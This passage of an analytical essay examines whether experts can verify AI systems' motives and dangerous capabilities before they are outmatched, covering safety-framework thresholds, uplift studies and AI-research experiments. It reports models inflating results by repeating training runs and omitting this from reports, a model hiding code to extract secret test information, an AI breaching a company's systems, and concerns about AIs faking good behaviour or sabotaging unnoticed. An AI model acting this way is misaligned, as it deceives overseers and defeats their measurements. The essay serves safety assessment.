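Some tests of motive are also impossible to run safely. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers cannot give a system a real chance to seize power just to see whether it would, because if it took the chance they might be unable to try again. They have to infer the answer from safer situations. Other situations, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, are safe, but nobody can arrange them.

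People draw conclusions like this about one another all the time. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder, although the friend has never had a good opportunity. That confidence comes from long experience with the friend and with people in general, and researchers might build up comparable experience with AI. They can run the same model through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time and see how each kind of training alters the results, none of which they could do with a person. Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a human to turn down a chance at world domination.

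We can learn about an AI's motives without a certificate, just as we can learn about a friend's. But Carlsmith thinks the hardest step is making sure that the AI isn't faking good behaviour, a problem few other sciences have. More behavioural data helps much less if the system has shaped the data to mislead.

### Evidence from inside the system

If examiners could read a system's motives from its internal workings, "it would not" might become easier to establish than "it cannot". They would still have to predict its behaviour in situations they couldn't test, but they could start from its reasons for behaving well. An examiner might find, for instance, that a system refused to cheat only because it had recognised a test, which thousands of trials without cheating could not establish. Anthropic's inspection of Claude Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of the test to some of the model's choices,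 is an early step towards this.

Carlsmith describes three ways to get this kind of access. Developers could build systems out of several AI models that communicate in readable text, which would record the system's plans as memos record a company's. They could study the numbers inside existing networks, an approach called interpretability. Or they could replace today's networks with a more transparent kind of AI, which is the most speculative option because nobody knows what that would be.

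A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determines its answer, and a system restricted to reasoning in readable text may be slower or more expensive than its competitors. Researchers are also far from understanding a whole network well enough to be confident they have missed nothing important. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of this interpretability work, since its experiments give quick feedback. But superhuman systems might use concepts that people cannot grasp, and some of what a network does might have no simple explanation. There is already a hint of the first problem in the study of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

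Mahran's one-sided bound also applies to tools that read a network's internal states. If such a tool gives different readings in two situations, the network must represent them differently. If the readings are the same, the network may still distinguish the situations in a way the tool doesn't detect. Finding signs of a hidden aim could therefore be strong evidence, but finding none has much the same weakness as a clean test record. Hubinger proposes judging models by how well people understand them, but could not say what would have to be true for such a judgment to be reliable.

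Examiners can do better by combining sources of evidence. Mahran shows that a system that controls only one source can hide only what all the others miss, provided the others remain accurate and the examiner checks them against one another. A written explanation adds little protection, because the system produces it the same way it produces its answers. A log of the system's actions would add more if the system cannot alter it, and so would readings of its internal states, to the extent that it cannot influence them.

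## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive before experts are outmatched

Even if experts eventually lose the ability to judge AI systems, this may happen too late to matter for safety. Developers promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, called risk thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe things that skilled people can already do. For example, to help a novice make a known weapon, a system has to give advice that a trained specialist would recognise as correct. If systems cross the thresholds while experts can still judge their work, developers can add the safeguards before the experts are outmatched.

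### The thresholds in current safety frameworks

Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets its lowest weapons threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, applies to systems that a well-funded team could use instead of recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic takes "a small number" to mean something like hundreds of people.

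A system can reach the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. Or AI progress could double in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a 9-fold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

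The policy also covers systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. A model reaches High in the biological and chemical category if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches High in self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical capabilities in cybersecurity include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

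Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. In the September 2025 version, one level was the ability to fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the company has since merged automated AI research and misalignment into one area of risk.

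These thresholds differ in how much the examiner has to know:

| A system reaches the threshold if it can | Who could recognise this |
|---|---|
| Guide a novice through making a known weapon | Many trained specialists |
| Replace a world-leading specialist in designing a new weapon | The few hundred other such specialists |
| Replace a company's research staff | No single expert, though the pace of progress might reveal it |
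| Sabotage a company's work without anyone noticing | Not the people it deceives |

The argument that erosion comes too late is strongest for the first of these and weakest for the last.

### Cyberattacks

In a common hacking test called capture the flag, the examiner hides a short piece of text on a protected computer, and the AI passes if it reports the text. An examiner who couldn't have broken in can still check the answer, so the test gives a lower bound on the AI's hacking ability even if that ability is superhuman.

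OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach its High level. By July 2026, the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

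In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its next model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the model as Astra and reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A breach of a real company's computers is strong evidence of an ability, and people can accept that evidence without judging how sophisticated the technique was.

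For cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities arrived while people could still recognise them. But only a year passed between a model that scored 27% on a hacking exercise and one for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical, its highest level of danger. People could still tell a successful attack from a failed one, but they could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. To show that a model falls short of Critical, testers would have to try hard to make it break into many well-defended systems, and few operators of power grids or hospitals would volunteer theirs.

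Anthropic's August risk report does not treat cyberattacks as a core threat, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls odd. The report therefore has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, the field with the clearest evidence.

### Biological weapons

Developers can't ethically let people make a biological weapon to test whether an AI system helps them, so they use uplift studies, which measure how much a system adds to what people could do without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the AI system, usually with its refusals removed. Both groups do the same task, and specialists mark the results.

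In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The ratio could not have exceeded 4, however good the AI was, because a perfect score is only four times 25%.

Making a weapon takes practical laboratory skill as well as a good plan, so someone can follow correct instructions and still contaminate every culture. Researchers can test this skill with harmless microbes that require similar techniques. They can also ask a system to diagnose failed experiments, or test separate steps of the process without letting anyone combine them. For each substitute, they must then argue that success would carry over to a real weapon, much as persuasion researchers have to extrapolate from gifts of less than £1.

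Laboratory studies with novices also need many participants. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a procedure with the internet alone and 10% can with an AI system. This doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried, but researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Each participant would need laboratory space and supervision, perhaps for weeks.

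For known weapons, these are problems of cost and ethics. The erosion argument has little force here because specialists already know which steps work, so they can grade a plan even if the system wrote it faster and more clearly than they could.

It applies much more strongly to novel weapons. Only a few hundred people may be qualified to judge a design, and a design that looks wrong to them might work. Nobody could responsibly build it to find out. As in Manheim's example of the correct drug that doctors refuse to prescribe, nobody sees the outcome that would settle the question.

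Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In its August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give the relevant attackers significant uplift but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

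The new wording may describe the danger better, but it is harder to test. A controlled study can, at least in principle, measure how much a system helps a team. But few people other than the world's best specialists can judge whether the system could replace one of them.

### AI research

AI research includes tasks that are easy to score, such as making a model train faster, and tasks that are not, such as choosing a promising question or recognising that an approach has failed. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents could carry out whole research projects.

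*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way of training an AI model. Their results were compared with those of a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for how slow Sol's method was and leaving out improvements that did not count. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

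The models' reports made both results look better than they were. Each model had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make its method appear to work. The best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Researchers had to check everything, but they found the problem.

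For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They had an unusual advantage as reviewers because they had worked on the same questions for months.

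The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had tested ambitious ideas on small, artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly identified many of the same faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

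Two papers is a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach to a better one. But they rated their confidence at four and five out of five, and the faults they named were ordinary. On this evidence, experts could still judge AI research in mid-2026.

More recent models have not closed the gap in judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

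Neither experiment is easy to repeat. The newer models that Epoch AI tried had probably been trained on descriptions of the human method, so the test no longer measured invention. The models still did not match that method. Kirgis and colleagues need unpublished papers and several days of the authors' time for each new test.

### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating whether the company's research as a whole had doubled in speed, which no test on a single paper can establish. It used internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

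The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, which is near the middle of that range. METR's baseline is not exactly the one in Anthropic's policy, but a closer match would not remove this much uncertainty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot interpret it themselves.

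Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but calls it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Both sides in this disagreement were trying to separate the effect of AI from the effects of more computing power and more staff, using a few noisy measurements. The threshold was therefore already hard to verify when AI could not yet do the researchers' job, let alone outperform them.

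Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed the same. For example, if good ideas became so hard to find that unaided progress fell to half its old speed, and AI doubled it, the pace would look normal even though half of Anthropic's progress would come from AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is fair if acceleration is the danger, but overall pace is then a poor measure of what the system can do.

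### What developers use when the tests run out

Since October 2024, Anthropic has required a broader argument that a model is far enough below a threshold, instead of tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance. It made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. These arguments have become harder to make. The Next Web reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability no longer registered improvements.

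When models saturate a developer's tests, one replacement is a staff survey, which Anthropic used for autonomy in its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Unlike outsiders, employees know what a model is like to work with every day. But they have a stake in the result, and colleagues share impressions, so 20 answers may provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones.

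Precaution can also replace a conclusive measurement. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without first establishing that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI follows the same reasoning in preparing for every new model to reach High in cybersecurity. A developer that adopts safeguards this way can tolerate an uncertain measurement, but it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

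OpenAI cannot substitute precaution for measurement at every level. Axios describes Critical as the level at which OpenAI considers a model unsafe to release. If OpenAI treated a model as Critical whenever it could not prove otherwise, it might have to stop releasing models. It therefore needs either a convincing upper bound on a model's capabilities or safeguards strong enough for a Critical model. In August it began rewriting the framework.

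Developers are also letting outsiders see more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. The company also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These steps would reduce secrecy, though METR already had unusual access and still ended up with a wide range.

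A system's motives can also make its capabilities hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. In one instance of cheating, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to extract information about secret tests. Counting a cheated task as a success may overstate the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have succeeded honestly.

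### Measurement after the first threshold

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer knows that stronger safeguards are due, but not how strong they will need to be a year later. Safeguards against lone amateurs may be too weak once a model can replace a leading weapons designer, because well-funded groups would then have a reason to steal it. To tell whether a model is approaching the next threshold, a developer has to know how far it has gone past the first.

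The argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage changes more fundamentally. Anthropic expects that a developer may at first rely heavily on what its systems cannot do. As the risk grows, the developer may need to show that its systems cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, that people are monitoring them, and that they are not inclined to deceive. In its main argument about sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then makes several claims about their motives. The report lists as a limitation that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

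An AI system's ability to deceive examiners is dangerous exactly when they fail to detect it. Experts therefore cannot be sure of recognising this threshold in time by watching the system's work, and the argument that their ability to verify capabilities erodes too late to matter does not apply. Developers can still plant sabotage themselves and see whether their monitors catch it, which tests the monitors against the best sabotage that people or other AI systems can devise.

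Developers could leave a wide safety margin, but it might not last long. Anthropic's first policy aimed to act while a model's effective computing power was still a factor of six below a threshold. The company later dropped that figure because it did not think the science could support a precise one. At the 9-fold annual growth Anthropic used as an illustration, a sixfold margin would last about ten months, or about five if AI doubled the speed of progress.

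Careful assessment takes up much of that time. METR's original measurements showed leading models' time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow by about 55% during an 11-week assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, that faster AI research could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and develop safeguards.

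### What each side should expect next

If dangerous capabilities arrive well before experts are outmatched, the experts should keep agreeing. As agents improve, reviewers in experiments like Kirgis and colleagues' should go from confidently rejecting their work to confidently accepting it. Weapons specialists who mark the same plans separately should continue to give similar marks. Better access should narrow METR's range. Developers should be able to announce that a model has crossed the research threshold while the best human researchers can still find flaws in its papers.

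If the erosion argument applies before dangerous capabilities arrive, reviewers should begin to disagree about work they have studied carefully, and some of the ideas they reject should turn out to be right. Developers would say more often that they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and less often that they know whether it has. They would also define more thresholds by effects that appear only after a model is in use, such as changes in the pace of research.

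Some of this has already happened, but mostly for other reasons. OpenAI's statement about Critical capabilities and METR's wide range reflect missing upper bounds and noisy data, which would be problems even if experts could judge every piece of work perfectly. To distinguish these problems from experts being outmatched, researchers could take, say, 100 ideas that reviewers had told an AI agent to abandon and 100 they had approved, and test each with the same computing budget. If the approved ideas succeeded much more often, the reviewers would still be good judges of the agent's work. If both groups succeeded equally often, the reviewers' approval would no longer be evidence of a good idea.

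There may be little time to answer this question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from METR's results that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems could be less than a year from improving themselves without human help. If so, developers would have to settle the question with models already in use or in training.
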